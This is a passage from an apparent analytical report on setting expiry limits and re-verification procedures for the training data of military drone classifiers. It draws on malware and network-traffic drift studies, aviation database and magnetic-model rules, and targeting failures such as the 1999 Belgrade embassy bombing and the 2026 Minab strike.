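Another dataset, CESNET-QUIC22, shows a loss over about a week. It covers four weeks in November 2022 and 102 kinds of traffic. *DataZoo* (Luxemburk and Hynek, 2023) cites a study that tested a neural network and a decision-tree model on it day by day. Performance dropped by up to 14% between the second and third weeks. The researchers attribute the drop to a change in the certificate that Google's servers send to prove their identity. Certificates travel in the first packets of a connection, so a new one alters the packet sizes that the classifiers rely on. If the researchers had shuffled the four weeks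 together, the training data would have contained both certificates and they would have missed the drop.

The losses also varied widely between services. In the year-long dataset, the drift detector raised at least one alarm for 83 of 159 services. When Soukup and colleagues removed the 28 most changeable services, the retrained model's average F1 rose to 0.91. Part of that gain may come from the easier task, and the model needed more updates than before (53). Still, the result is another reason to measure the drone's decline separately for each vehicle type.

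### Malware detectors over four years

Malware is the closest civilian counterpart to a military target because its developers deliberately change it to escape detection. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the 2018 paper, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and kept malware at about 10% of each month's apps. They trained two published detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on the 2014 apps and tested them on every later month without retraining. Drebin is a simple linear model, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features, such as the permissions an app requests.

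| Test data | F1, Drebin | F1, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Even in the first year, both detectors scored much lower than they had in the random split. Unrealistic class shares, a problem raised in the 2018 paper, inflate scores further. Both detectors scored 0.98 in a random split where 90% of the apps were malware.

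The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. Measured in three-month periods, Drebin stayed at about 0.75 for nine months, then dropped to 0.62 and 0.50 in the next two periods. It later fell to 0.31, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth year, and ended at 0.14. Someone who stopped checking after the first nine months would have missed the start of the decline.

To compare detectors, the researchers use *area under time*, the average height of the performance curve. With F(k) as the F1 score in month k and N months of testing,

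AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ [F(k) + F(k + 1)] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Over 48 months, Drebin scores 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. The measure has caught on, and *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware-detection contest that ranks its entrants by it. But it discards the information needed to set a time limit. A detector that scored 0.9 for two years and then 0.1 for two years would also have an area under time of 0.50, and so would one that scored 0.5 throughout. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating it over shorter windows as well.

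For military use, the most worrying result is that recall fell during the first two years while precision remained stable. Averaged over those 24 months, Drebin's precision was 0.85 and its recall was 0.49, so most of what it flagged was malware, but it missed about half of the malware.

The same could happen with the drone. Suppose its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while its false-positive rate stays at 0.05 and 20% of vehicles are still targets. Among 1,000 vehicles, it now flags 120 targets instead of 180, and still flags 40 civilian vehicles. It misses 80 targets instead of 20, but its precision drops only from 82% to 75%, which analysts who see only the flags could easily overlook.

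More sophisticated models didn't solve the problem. In the earlier study, deep learning seemed to age better than the older methods. With the longer dataset, DeepDrebin did better than Drebin in the second year, but the two were almost level over all four years. Changing the mix of the training data mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in training to 95%, Drebin's average recall over 48 months rose from 0.39 to 0.75, but its precision fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

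Kan and colleagues also examined malicious Windows programs and PDF files and found less drift, so even within malware detection the rate depends on what the classifier classifies.

### Newer malware results

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended the record to 2025 with a dataset of 858,859 Android apps. The dataset starts in 2013 and omits 2015, for which too few apps were available. They trained six kinds of model on apps from 2013 and tested them on three later periods. The table shows one of the better models, a decision-tree model called LightGBM, next to a method that received 400 newly labelled apps every month and retrained on them.

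| Test period | F1, LightGBM, never retrained | F1, retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Most of the loss occurred within the first few years, with no steady trend after that. Some models did better in 2018–2025 than in 2016–2017. Results also varied widely between individual years, with a standard deviation of 0.24 around LightGBM's average for the last period. An old classifier's age is therefore at best a rough guide to how badly it will perform.

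Retraining helped a lot, but 400 labels a month did not prevent a large decline. The retraining method also mattered. A second technique, CADE, scored only 0.21 in the last period, worse than the models with no retraining.

Given one malicious and one harmless app from 2018–2025, the old LightGBM model still scored the malicious one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 98% in 2014. Together with an F1 of 0.36, this suggests that part of the loss came from the cut-off above which the model labels an app malicious, or from a change in the share of apps that were malicious. A new cut-off might have recovered some of the loss without retraining, though choosing it would require fresh labels.

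Kamol and colleagues also found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones had. Developers of ordinary software adopt new functions and libraries without thinking about malware detectors. Similarly, a drone's false-positive rate may rise even if the enemy's vehicles look the same, because farmers have bought new tractors or aid agencies have brought in lorries unlike any in the classifier's training data.

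Classifiers lose accuracy because known malware families change, as well as because new ones appear. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested models that sort malware into families, using only families that appeared in both the older training data and the newer test data. The models still did substantially worse than in a random split. One model's F1, averaged over families, was 43% when its training data stopped at 2020 and 62% when it stopped at 2022. The equivalent for the drone would be failing to recognise a familiar tank because its crew had welded a cage on top.

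Two other recent papers report steep declines, but their figures need more caution because they come from developers comparing older detectors with their own product. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a detector called CL-Malware, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. *MARD* (2026) also tests CL-Malware on apps from 2017 to 2021, from the same archive, but reports 71.4% for 2021. The difference of about ten percentage points shows how much the choice of apps and settings affects these numbers.

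Both papers claim that their own systems barely decline. *Moirae*'s accuracy remains between about 87% and 92%, although its recall falls to about 77% in 2021. The system needs no training on old apps, so it might avoid ageing altogether, but a test split by date may not show whether it does. If the general-purpose model inside such a system was trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test, and the split would no longer separate past from future. The only reliable test for such a system uses apps that appeared after developers finished training the underlying model.

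### The claim that 91% of models degrade

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and found that quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. None of the models was a classifier, although the 91% seems to be the general figure that people who argue for regular retraining often need. The models all predicted quantities: flight delays at 15 American airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, temperature and humidity in Basel, and examination delays, not diagnoses, at four outpatient facilities.

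For each combination, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some later date. They measured the change as

relative error = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at training time)

A value of 1 means no change. Because the errors are squared, a value of 2 means the typical error has grown by about 41%. At one point the researchers treat 2 as the limit for an accurate model, but they do not state what increase counts as degradation in the 91% figure. That figure might include models whose error rose by a few per cent as well as models that became useless. The 128 combinations also aren't independent, since each dataset appears four times and all the datasets come from four fields. The figure is therefore weak evidence that nine in ten military classifiers will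 fail, and even weaker evidence of when they will fail.

Accuracy changed differently from model to model. Some models had nearly constant errors for several years, while others were accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after performing well for a year, but a simple linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. How long training data remain usable therefore depends partly on the model, and a team that replaces its model cannot assume that the new one will decline as the old one did.

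The results of Vela and colleagues support the claim that the size of a change in the data is a poor predictor of how much it worsens a given model's performance. Their broader conclusion, that ageing is separate from drift and that the remedy lies in the models rather than the data, is less useful and goes too far. As with classifiers, a fixed model's expected error changes only if the joint distribution of the inputs and the quantity to be predicted changes. The researchers chose datasets in which that quantity showed no abrupt jumps, but its relation to the inputs could still have shifted.

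They also found errors that rose and fell with the seasons. A weather model trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year. The example classifier was trained on images taken between May and September, so it may do badly in winter and appear to recover in May. Comparing its accuracy from one summer to the next would not reveal a winter drop.

### What carries over to military classifiers

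Accounts from Ukraine suggest that people who build military classifiers expect their data to age quickly. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reports that the defence ministry has set up a platform that gives allies and companies constantly updated datasets from the war. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov says it includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The Ukrainian news report *Україна першою у світі тренує AI для дронів на реальних даних*, from SUD.UA, adds that the data are already used to train the networks that detect ground and air targets in DELTA, the army's battlefield management system.

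These claims come from a minister who is seeking partners for the project. Neither account gives a retraining interval or the amount of accuracy an old model loses. Fresh images arrive every day, but the drones at the front may not receive a new model every day, because someone still has to label the images, train and test the model, and load it onto the aircraft.

The radar experiments on viewing angles and vehicle equipment don't fill this gap, because they measure how accuracy changes with conditions rather than over time. An army that has a decline curve for a fielded classifier has good reason to keep it secret, because it would show the enemy how well new camouflage was working. Until planners can see such a curve, they have to rely on civilian results, some of which transfer to military classifiers better than others.

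The malware studies are relevant because they involve an opponent who adapts. In those studies, recall fell while precision held up. This pattern should be common wherever an enemy changes its targets to avoid detection, because each successful change makes the classifier miss a target and flag nothing. Decoys would lower precision instead, so an army should expect both effects.

The speed of decline transfers much less well from malware to military classifiers. Malware authors can release a new version to thousands of phones in a day, whereas an army needs years to introduce a new tank. But soldiers can put up a net in minutes, and if it works, others along the whole front may copy it within weeks. It would therefore be dangerous to assume that a drone's classifier will have a nine-month plateau like Drebin's.

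A change in equipment may ruin a classifier overnight, as new monitoring equipment did to the network traffic classifier in March 2022. A new camera, a replacement lens, or a software update that compresses video differently could do the same to the drone's classifier. These changes have known dates, and the army usually makes them itself, so it can test the classifier beforehand.

Satellite images are a closer match than apps or packets for the slower changes in buildings, roads and land use. Two public benchmarks, WILDS and Wild-Time, include satellite images split by year, which a team without military data could use to practise testing by date. Like other civilian data, though, they would probably understate how much accuracy declines in a war.

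An army can also produce its own curve with little extra work. Soukup and colleagues kept one copy of their model unchanged while they updated the other. The drone's developers could do the same by running the original release on every new set of labelled images, even after a newer version has replaced it in the field. They would need to be patient if the samples were small, because with 100 labelled targets a month, a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.80 between one month and the next is only just distinguishable from chance.

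## Setting a time limit on training data

A *validity limit* is the date, event or condition after which nobody may rely on a dataset until someone has re-verified it. The first limit has to be in place when the classifier enters service, before the army has its own data on how accuracy declines over time. Civilian results could support limits from a week to several years. The team can still set a limit if it states how fast it expects accuracy to fall, how often it expects the enemy to change something important, and how much risk it will accept.

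### Four kinds of limit

A calendar date is the simplest limit. A clock on the drone can enforce it, and it takes effect even if nobody has noticed a change. But the date isn't tied to when conditions change. The enemy may repaint its vehicles a week after approval or leave them alone for two years.

A limit can instead depend on a named event, such as the first sighting of a new target variant or a change of camera. An army knows in advance when it will change its own cameras, but somebody has to spot a new enemy variant, realise that it matters and tell the people who run the classifier. If no report arrives, they can't tell whether nothing has changed or nobody looked. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, deals with this problem by requiring a notice even when there are no changes to publish for a coming date. An army could likewise require a monthly report on new vehicles,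 even when there are none, and treat a missing report as an event that ends the training data's validity.

Under a boundary condition, the training data stop being valid when the drone leaves the region, season or other conditions in the statement of applicability, and become valid again when it returns. The drone can apply some of these limits itself because it can measure its position and the height of the sun. The checklist from Stumborg and colleagues includes a "soft" switch of this kind, which turns off the autonomous functions but allows them to resume under set conditions. It also has a question about whether the commander finds out when a higher authority has overridden a switch, because a commander who doesn't know might count on a limit that is no longer in force. Boundary conditions don't help with anything the drone can't sense, such as decoys.

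The shortest limit is a single mission, with approval expiring when the drone lands. The commander decides using that day's intelligence, and the enemy has only hours to change anything. This limit suits strikes near civilians, or a front where tactics change weekly. However, it takes a lot of staff time, and an officer who signs the same form every morning may stop reading it. The drone also meets too few targets in one mission to measure recall, so the results are little help in judging whether the next mission is safe.

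An army can use all four kinds at once, with the first limit reached taking effect.

### The World Magnetic Model

The World Magnetic Model has had both a time limit and an error limit. Navigators use it to convert compass headings into true directions, and NOAA's *World Magnetic Model Out-of-Cycle Release* lists military applications and commercial airlines among the model's users. Like a classifier, the model is built from past data, and its error grows as the Earth's magnetic field changes. Each edition expires after five years. A US military specification also sets a 1-degree cap on the average error in one output, the angle between magnetic north and the grid lines on a polar map.

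The 2015 edition reached the error cap before its end date. In early 2018, scientists predicted that the error would pass 1 degree by the end of that year or early in 2019 (Chulliat, Brown and colleagues, 2019, *Out-of-Cycle Update of the US/UK World Magnetic Model for 2015-2020*). Fast-moving fluid in the Earth's outer core caused the error, which mainly affected the Arctic. The scientists fitted a replacement to newer data and released it in early 2019, almost a year ahead of schedule. Because the error was regional, they allowed systems not used above 55 degrees north to keep the old version.

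The cap applied to both polar regions combined, which hid how large the error was in the north. Chulliat and colleagues calculate that the error in the northern region alone had passed 1 degree by early 2018, while the error in the southern region stayed well below that. A limit on the example classifier's overall recall could hide a failure in the same way, because the overall figure of 0.90 combines 0.95 for tracked vehicles with 0.75 for wheeled ones.

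NGA, the US agency that makes military maps, added another limit in the next edition, *World Magnetic Model 2020*. It describes new "blackout zones" where the field points so steeply downwards that navigators should not trust a compass.

### A limit for gradual decline

Suppose the officer in charge sets a floor of 0.80 for the example classifier's recall, and the last labelled audit found 0.90. If recall falls by the same amount every month, then

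limit = (recall at the audit − floor) / monthly fall

If the classifier's score falls by 0.01 a month, the time limit is (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.01 = 10 months. At a pessimistic 0.02 a month, the limit is 5 months. The officer should choose 5 months, because if that is too short, the only consequence is an earlier check. Both rates are assumptions, and the team should replace them with its own figures once it has audited an unchanged copy of the classifier a few times.

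The formula also assumes that the audit measured recall exactly. With 400 targets, a measured recall of 0.90 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If true recall was 0.87, the pessimistic limit shrinks to three and a half months. With 100 targets, true recall could be 0.84, and the limit falls to two months. A team that can't run a large audit should therefore set a shorter limit.

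Another assumption is that the mix of targets stays the same. If three quarters of them are wheeled, recall is 0.80 on the first day and the classifier has no margin. The boundary conditions should therefore include a change in the mix.

The least safe assumption is that performance declines steadily. The malware detector Drebin's performance held for nine months and then dropped steeply, so a time limit extrapolated from those nine months would have been far too late. Setting a limit that accounts for sudden changes requires a separate calculation.

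### A limit for sudden changes

Suppose that a threat change matters if it would push recall below the floor at once, as nets on every lorry might. Suppose also that such changes arrive at random, once in 10 months on average, and are equally likely in every month whatever has happened before. The probability that none has occurred by month t is then

P(no change by t) = exp(−t/10)

If the officer accepts a 20% chance of a change before the limit, then exp(−t/10) = 0.80 and t = −10 · ln 0.80, or 2.2 months. If the limit were instead set at the average of 10 months, the chance of at least one change before it would be 63%.

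| Accepted chance of a change | Limit if changes come every 10 months on average | Limit if they come every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 0.5 months |
| 20% | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 50% | 6.9 months | 3.5 months |

The average would have to come from intelligence records, for instance six important changes in five years, or one every ten months. With so few changes to estimate from, the true average could plausibly be just under five months, which would make the limit about half as long.

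Both clocks start when the drone takes the images for the last successful labelled audit, because that is the latest date on which recall is known to have been above the floor and not ruined by a threat change. If people then need a month to establish the true classes, only 1.2 of the 2.2 months remain when they finish. A failed audit doesn't restart either clock.

Suppose the classifier passes an audit on images from 1 July 2027. The pessimistic rate of decline gives a limit of 1 December, the threat calculation gives 6 September, and the tested season ends on 30 September. The data are valid until the earliest of these dates, 6 September. If the army changes the camera in August, or a scout photographs a new missile launcher before the limit, the data expire that day.

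The two calculations are not quite independent. At the pessimistic rate, recall would fall to about 0.86 by early September. A new kind of camouflage that lowers recall by seven percentage points would then push it below the floor, although the same camouflage wouldn't have done so in July. As the margin shrinks, more of the enemy's changes are large enough to push recall below the floor, so 2.2 months is slightly optimistic.

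### An enemy who reacts

The constant rate is reasonable for changes unrelated to the classifier, such as deliveries of a new lorry. It doesn't fit an enemy who is losing vehicles to the drone and looking for a way to stop it. The enemy starts looking when the classifier enters service, and the chance of finding a way in any given month probably rises with experience.

Suppose the rate starts at 0.1 changes a month and rises by another 0.1 with every month of use. The probability of no change by month t becomes

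P(no change by t) = exp(−0.1 · (t + t²/2))

At 2.2 months, the chance of a change is now about 37% instead of 20%. Keeping it at 20% would require a limit of 1.3 months. A successful audit then would show that the enemy hadn't yet found an answer, but the enemy would still be looking and would know more than before, so the next limit would have to be 0.8 months. Each period has to be shorter than the last when the enemy is reacting, whereas a constant rate would allow periods of equal length.

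The enemy may also choose when to act. With random changes and a limit of 2.2 months, the army would spend on average about a week of each period relying on a classifier that no longer worked. If the enemy learned the audit dates and put up its nets the day after one, the army could rely on a failed classifier for almost the full 2.2 months. An enemy with a good trick might save it for an offensive, when missed targets do the most damage. The army should therefore keep its audit dates secret and vary them.

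### Severity of harm and the cost of withdrawal

The figure of 20% is a choice, and the right choice depends on what happens if the classifier is wrong and what the army loses by withdrawing it. Let c be the cost of one re-verification, including any time without the classifier, h the harm from a month of relying on it after a threat change, m the average number of months between changes, and T the limit. If T is short compared with m, the chance of a change during one period is about T/m. On average it comes halfway through and leaves T/2 months of harm. The total cost per month is then approximately

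c/T + hT/(2m)

and it is lowest when

T = √(2mc/h)

With m = 10 and a re-verification that costs a quarter as much as a month of harm, the limit is again 2.2 months. Quadrupling the harm halves the limit to 1.1 months, and quadrupling the cost of re-verification doubles it to about 4.5 months. Nobody can put a precise figure on lost lives, so the formula works better for comparing two uses of the same classifier than for setting a date. The limit can be longer when the classifier prompts an analyst to look at a picture than when it directs a weapon.

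Aviation regulators make the same distinction. America's regulator, the FAA, requires a current navigation database for instrument flight but not for visual flight. When pilots fly on instruments, an error in the data could steer them towards a hill they can't see.

The FAA also takes into account the disruption caused by withdrawing equipment. Radio beacons aligned with magnetic north gradually go out of alignment as the field moves. To realign one, the FAA has to shut it down, recertify it and check it with a test flight, and it does this only when the error reaches at least 6 degrees. The World Magnetic Model has a tolerance of 1 degree, but most users can update it by replacing a single file. The two tolerances aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average over polar regions and the other applies to a single beacon. Still, it makes sense to tolerate more error where correcting it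 takes equipment out of service.

In some military uses, withdrawing a classifier is itself dangerous. If the drone warns a convoy about vehicles ahead, switching off its classifier means the soldiers have to rely on what analysts can spot in the raw video. Suppose the analysts alone would find 60% of the targets in time. A classifier with a recall of 0.78 is below the floor but still better than the analysts alone, so when its training data expires, there should be an urgent check and a warning to users before anyone considers switching it off.

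### The 28-day cycle for flight data

Aircraft computers carry databases of routes, beacons, runways and landing procedures, all of which change. ICAO wants pilots, controllers and aircraft systems to work from the same information, so its members bring important changes into force on agreed dates. These dates are 28 days apart, according to Airservices Australia's *Document amendment calendar*. Information has to reach users at least 28 days before it takes effect, and planned changes that affect navigation databases may take effect only on these dates. The FAA reports an average of 2,800 changes to its airport-procedure charts in every 56-day cycle.

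The FAA's *Updated Information on Navigation Database Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL) Relief*, a notice from June 2017, stopped applying the rules for faulty equipment to expired navigation databases, because an expired database still works. Operators may keep flying with one if they first verify the data for their route, for example against current charts. If the charts for that route have changed, they shouldn't use the database. NBAA, the trade association for American business aviation, points out that the policy helps aircraft on long trips to places with no internet access or maintenance facilities.

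That arrangement works only if pilots can do the check. An earlier discussion paper, the FAA's *Use of Charts to Validate NAV Database Information*, argued that pilots overseas couldn't tell whether a chart had been amended. In the United States they would have needed complete sets of old and new charts, because the procedures in the database carried no amendment number. A drone unit would have the same difficulty if it couldn't tell which dataset its classifier was trained on. Stumborg and colleagues suggest that a system should log the training data behind every algorithm it uses, which would solve this.

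Aviation's 28-day update cycle does not transfer to military classifiers, because aviation authorities can hold a planned change until the next agreed date and an enemy won't. The useful parts are the fixed schedule, the notice that nothing has changed, and the rule that people can keep using expired data if they check it for the particular route.

### Inspection and calibration intervals

Aircraft inspections show how to combine a time limit with a limit on use. Under US flight rules, an aircraft needs an inspection every 12 months, and one that carries passengers for hire also needs one every 100 flying hours. Operators may exceed the 100 hours by up to 10 to reach a place that can do the inspection, but they must subtract the extra hours from the next interval. Mechanics also inspect an aircraft after a hard landing, even if its last inspection was recent. Flying hours could matter for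 the drone too, since every flight gives the enemy another chance to learn what the drone detects.

Laboratories that calibrate measuring instruments often adjust the time between calibrations based on the results. If a pressure gauge is still accurate when it comes back, they may wait longer before the next calibration, and if it has drifted out of tolerance, they shorten the wait. An army could treat a classifier's gradual decline the same way, raising or lowering the assumed monthly fall in performance after each audit. It shouldn't lengthen the limit for sudden changes because of a good audit result, since an enemy that has failed to defeat the classifier for six months may be close to succeeding.

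### Rules that set an expiry date

None of the military or civil rules discussed so far sets a numerical time limit on training data, though some army may have an unpublished rule that does. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for a review after model updates. But according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, it doesn't specify which updates are "substantial" enough to require new validation, or how often retrained models should be re-evaluated. They consider Britain's 2024 guidance a stronger start because it proposes certification and outside audits, but it isn't binding.

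A single time limit for every classifier would be a poor rule, because a model that recognises bridges should last much longer than one that recognises camouflaged lorries. It would be more useful to require every programme to state its own limit, the assumptions behind it and the name of the person allowed to extend it.

### Are fixed dates arbitrary?

Critics of fixed dates have a good case. Age predicted performance poorly in the civilian studies, where some models stayed accurate for years and others failed within days. A fixed date also triggers unnecessary checks. With a limit of 2.2 months and a constant rate of threat changes, about four checks in five would find no such change. Monitoring the classifier and acting when something goes wrong would seem better.

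With a calendar limit, somebody has to check the classifier even when every monitor looks normal. This matters because monitoring can't detect every important failure. A drone team that sees only what the classifier flags can't count missed targets, and unlabelled images don't reveal decoys. Four of the five checks find nothing, but the team has to do them all to discover the failure in the fifth case within weeks. A date adds little in network traffic, where correct labels arrive with the data.

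The exact date is still partly arbitrary, since the calculations above gave anything from about a week to ten months depending on the assumptions. But the assumptions are written down, so an intelligence officer who thinks the threat changes every five months can say so, and the limit will change. The more serious danger is that people treat the date as a guarantee, which could make the limit worse than having none. An officer might ignore reports of new camouflage because the data are "good until September", or renew the limit each time without an audit.

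When a time limit passes, the army stops relying on the classifier's results until someone has checked them, but it can keep all the training data. This answers a further objection from critics, that expiry dates throw away useful data. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether developers retain every earlier version of the training data for inspection. An army that deleted old versions couldn't investigate a past mistake, and it would lose images it might need again if the enemy went back to an old paint scheme.

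### Which old examples to keep in training

Developers still have to decide which stored examples to use when they train the next version. Abassi (2019), in *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification*, calls this the data expiration problem. The simplest policy is to drop every example older than a fixed age. Accuracy falls if the limit is high enough to keep examples that contradict present conditions, but if it is too low, the model overfits to the few examples that remain. The drone's developers would soon have too few examples because targets are rare.

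Abassi reports an earlier finding that developers should keep old data according to how closely its "class distribution" resembles that of current data, whatever its age. The phrase seems to mean which inputs belong to which class, rather than how common each class is, because the paper's illustrations show the boundary between two classes moving over time. By that standard, last winter's images of vehicles in snow are more useful in December than September's images of green fields, and a six-month cut-off would delete them before the team needed them. But images from last month may already be harmful if they show a type of civilian lorry that the enemy has since requisitioned.

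Developers can use recent labelled images to decide how much each batch of old data should count. They train a separate classifier on each batch, test all of them on the recent images, and combine their answers in a weighted vote. Abassi describes weights that are inversely proportional to each classifier's expected error, and close to zero for any batch that contradicts current conditions. Simple inverse weights would not fall that low, because a classifier that was wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss, would still get a fifth of the weight of one that was wrong 10% of the time. Developers would need to add a cut-off to remove such classifiers from the vote.

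The method needs fresh labels, which labelled audits can supply. But if the developers use all the audit images to choose the weights, they can't use the same images to show that the new version works, because they will have fitted it to those images. Before choosing the weights, they should set aside a random set of audit images for testing, preferably keeping all the images of any one vehicle in the same set.

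## Re-verifying the operating environment and the target data

When a validity limit passes, a team has to re-verify the dataset. It compares each field of the statement of applicability with current intelligence and field reports and lists what has changed. It also collects recent images, establishes what the vehicles in them were, and tests the classifier under each condition separately. The officer in charge then renews, narrows or withdraws the dataset's approval.

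The example classifier's data expire on 6 September 2027. If people need a month to establish the true classes, the drone must finish taking the audit images by early August. The comparison with intelligence has to come even earlier, because the team can't decide what to photograph until it knows what has changed.

### Comparing the statement with current reports

No single office can answer for every field, so the statement should name who reports on each one.

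| Field | Who reports on it | Events that call for an early check |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and use | Operations staff | A new task; flags that start to direct fire |
| Region, terrain, season and light | Planners, weather forecasters | A move to another district; early snow |
| Sensor and angle | Maintenance crews, the camera's maker | A new lens, camera or video software |
| Targets | Intelligence analysts, engineers who examine captured vehicles | The first sighting of a new variant |
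| Civilian objects | Civil-affairs officers, aid agencies | A new lorry fleet; refugees on the roads |
| Concealment and decoys | Front-line units, imagery analysts | The first confirmed decoy; nets on a new type of vehicle |
| Electronic interference | Electronic-warfare units | Jamming in a district that had none |

For each field, the person responsible answers "changed", "unchanged" or "unknown" and gives the date of the latest observation. The date matters because a report signed in July may be based on photographs taken in March. The team should treat "unknown" as a possible change and test for it.

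Other events justify an early check of every field. One is the capture of a drone, because the enemy may then be able to run the classifier on its own vehicles and find out which changes to them defeat the classifier. Others are a strike on the wrong object and an alarm from the automatic checks that run between audits.

Suppose that in July 2027 the terrain, season and camera are unchanged, but front-line units have photographed nets over military vehicles in one of the drone's two districts, an aid agency has brought in 40 heavy lorries, and nobody knows whether the enemy is using decoys. The team has to test the classifier on netted vehicles and on the aid lorries, and find out how many apparent targets are decoys.

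### How enemies adapt

Different kinds of adaptation call for different evidence. For concealment, the team needs images of scenes where it knows the enemy had hidden vehicles. Decoys need their own label, because if the team labels them "target", it will count every flagged decoy as a success. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in telling the story, but it shows that the side that fires may not realize it hit a decoy and can record the replica as a destroyed launcher.

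Armies also modify vehicles. Since 2024, Russian crews in Ukraine have welded large metal shells over some tanks to protect them from drones. The vehicle is still a tank, but its outline has changed, even though the crew may not have been thinking about image classifiers. Engineers who examine captured vehicles can tell the team whether one crew improvised a modification or a whole brigade has adopted it.

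New tactics can change where targets are found without changing how they look. After Ukraine received longer-range American rockets in 2022, Russian forces moved ammunition depots farther from the front. After a change like that, the team has to update the expected prevalence of targets in each place.

### Belgrade in 1999

The comparison with current intelligence fails if somebody knows about a change but nobody updates the record. This has happened with target databases, which are separate from a classifier's training data.

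On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency about 300 metres away. An officer had estimated the agency's position from its street address and some maps, using a method too imprecise for bombing. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy in the part of the city it had left in 1996. Some American officials knew where it had moved, but the people checking the target didn't consult them. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

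The officer's bad estimate, not the outdated record, sent the bomber to the embassy, but the record disabled the safeguard against such estimates. Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who presented the explanation in Beijing, said reviewers had compared the target's coordinates only with information already in the database. He called this a circular process that could not uncover the original error. An audit would be circular in the same way if its labels came from the database that supplied the training labels.

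### Minab in 2026

Both news organisations and an official inquiry blame outdated target data for the strike on the school in Minab. In the Los Angeles Times' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026), the Associated Press cites a person familiar with the military's preliminary finding, who said US Central Command (Centcom) relied on coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence and that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the old database entry was only part of the reason for the strike.

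After the analyst's 2019 remark, people reviewed the same building several more times, but nobody updated its entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). At least two systems in which analysts record remarks on images were not connected to the targeting database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual input. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged MIDB "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as authoritative.

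The same account suggests how much work a refresh takes. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. From 2017, a similar effort covered several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical updates alone took more than a year. An army that waits for a crisis to check its records or training data will probably not have time to update them.

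The attack in Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) that this plan left less time to finalise targets. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but the Maven software cut much of that work to several minutes. Maven did not update the old records, and its maker, Palantir, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it says it has already caught some anomalies.

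Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. The officials don't know whether a review would have raised the alarm. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders the Pentagon polled in 2025 wanted to keep the civilian-harm programme, and by August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it.

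In one further check, which joint doctrine calls an "optional process", officials look at new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom did vet targets before the campaign, so having the process was evidently not enough. As Human Rights Watch points out, the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. An army should make re-verification of training data compulsory too, and name the person who does it, because staff who are short of time will skip an optional check or assume that the software has done it.

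### Establishing the true classes

Once the team knows what has changed, it collects images from the last few weeks that include the new conditions. It should choose flights and times at random within each district. If the pilots choose, they may favour clear days and busy roads.

People then have to establish what each vehicle was without using the classifier's answer. The best evidence is a report from a soldier who has stood next to the vehicle. Otherwise, analysts can use sharper images, a different sensor or several days of observation. They should not see whether the classifier flagged the vehicle, because a flag makes an ambiguous shape look more like a tank. Two analysts should label each vehicle independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

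Even with great effort, the truth may remain in doubt. After the Kosovo campaign of 1999, NATO reduced its estimate of the Yugoslav tanks it had hit from about 120 to 93. In 2000, Newsweek reported that an unpublished Air Force inspection on the ground had confirmed only 14. NATO officers argued that Yugoslav forces had removed damaged vehicles. This is plausible, and it makes the true number hard to recover. Neither pilots' reports nor a count of wrecks made weeks later would have provided good labels for an audit.

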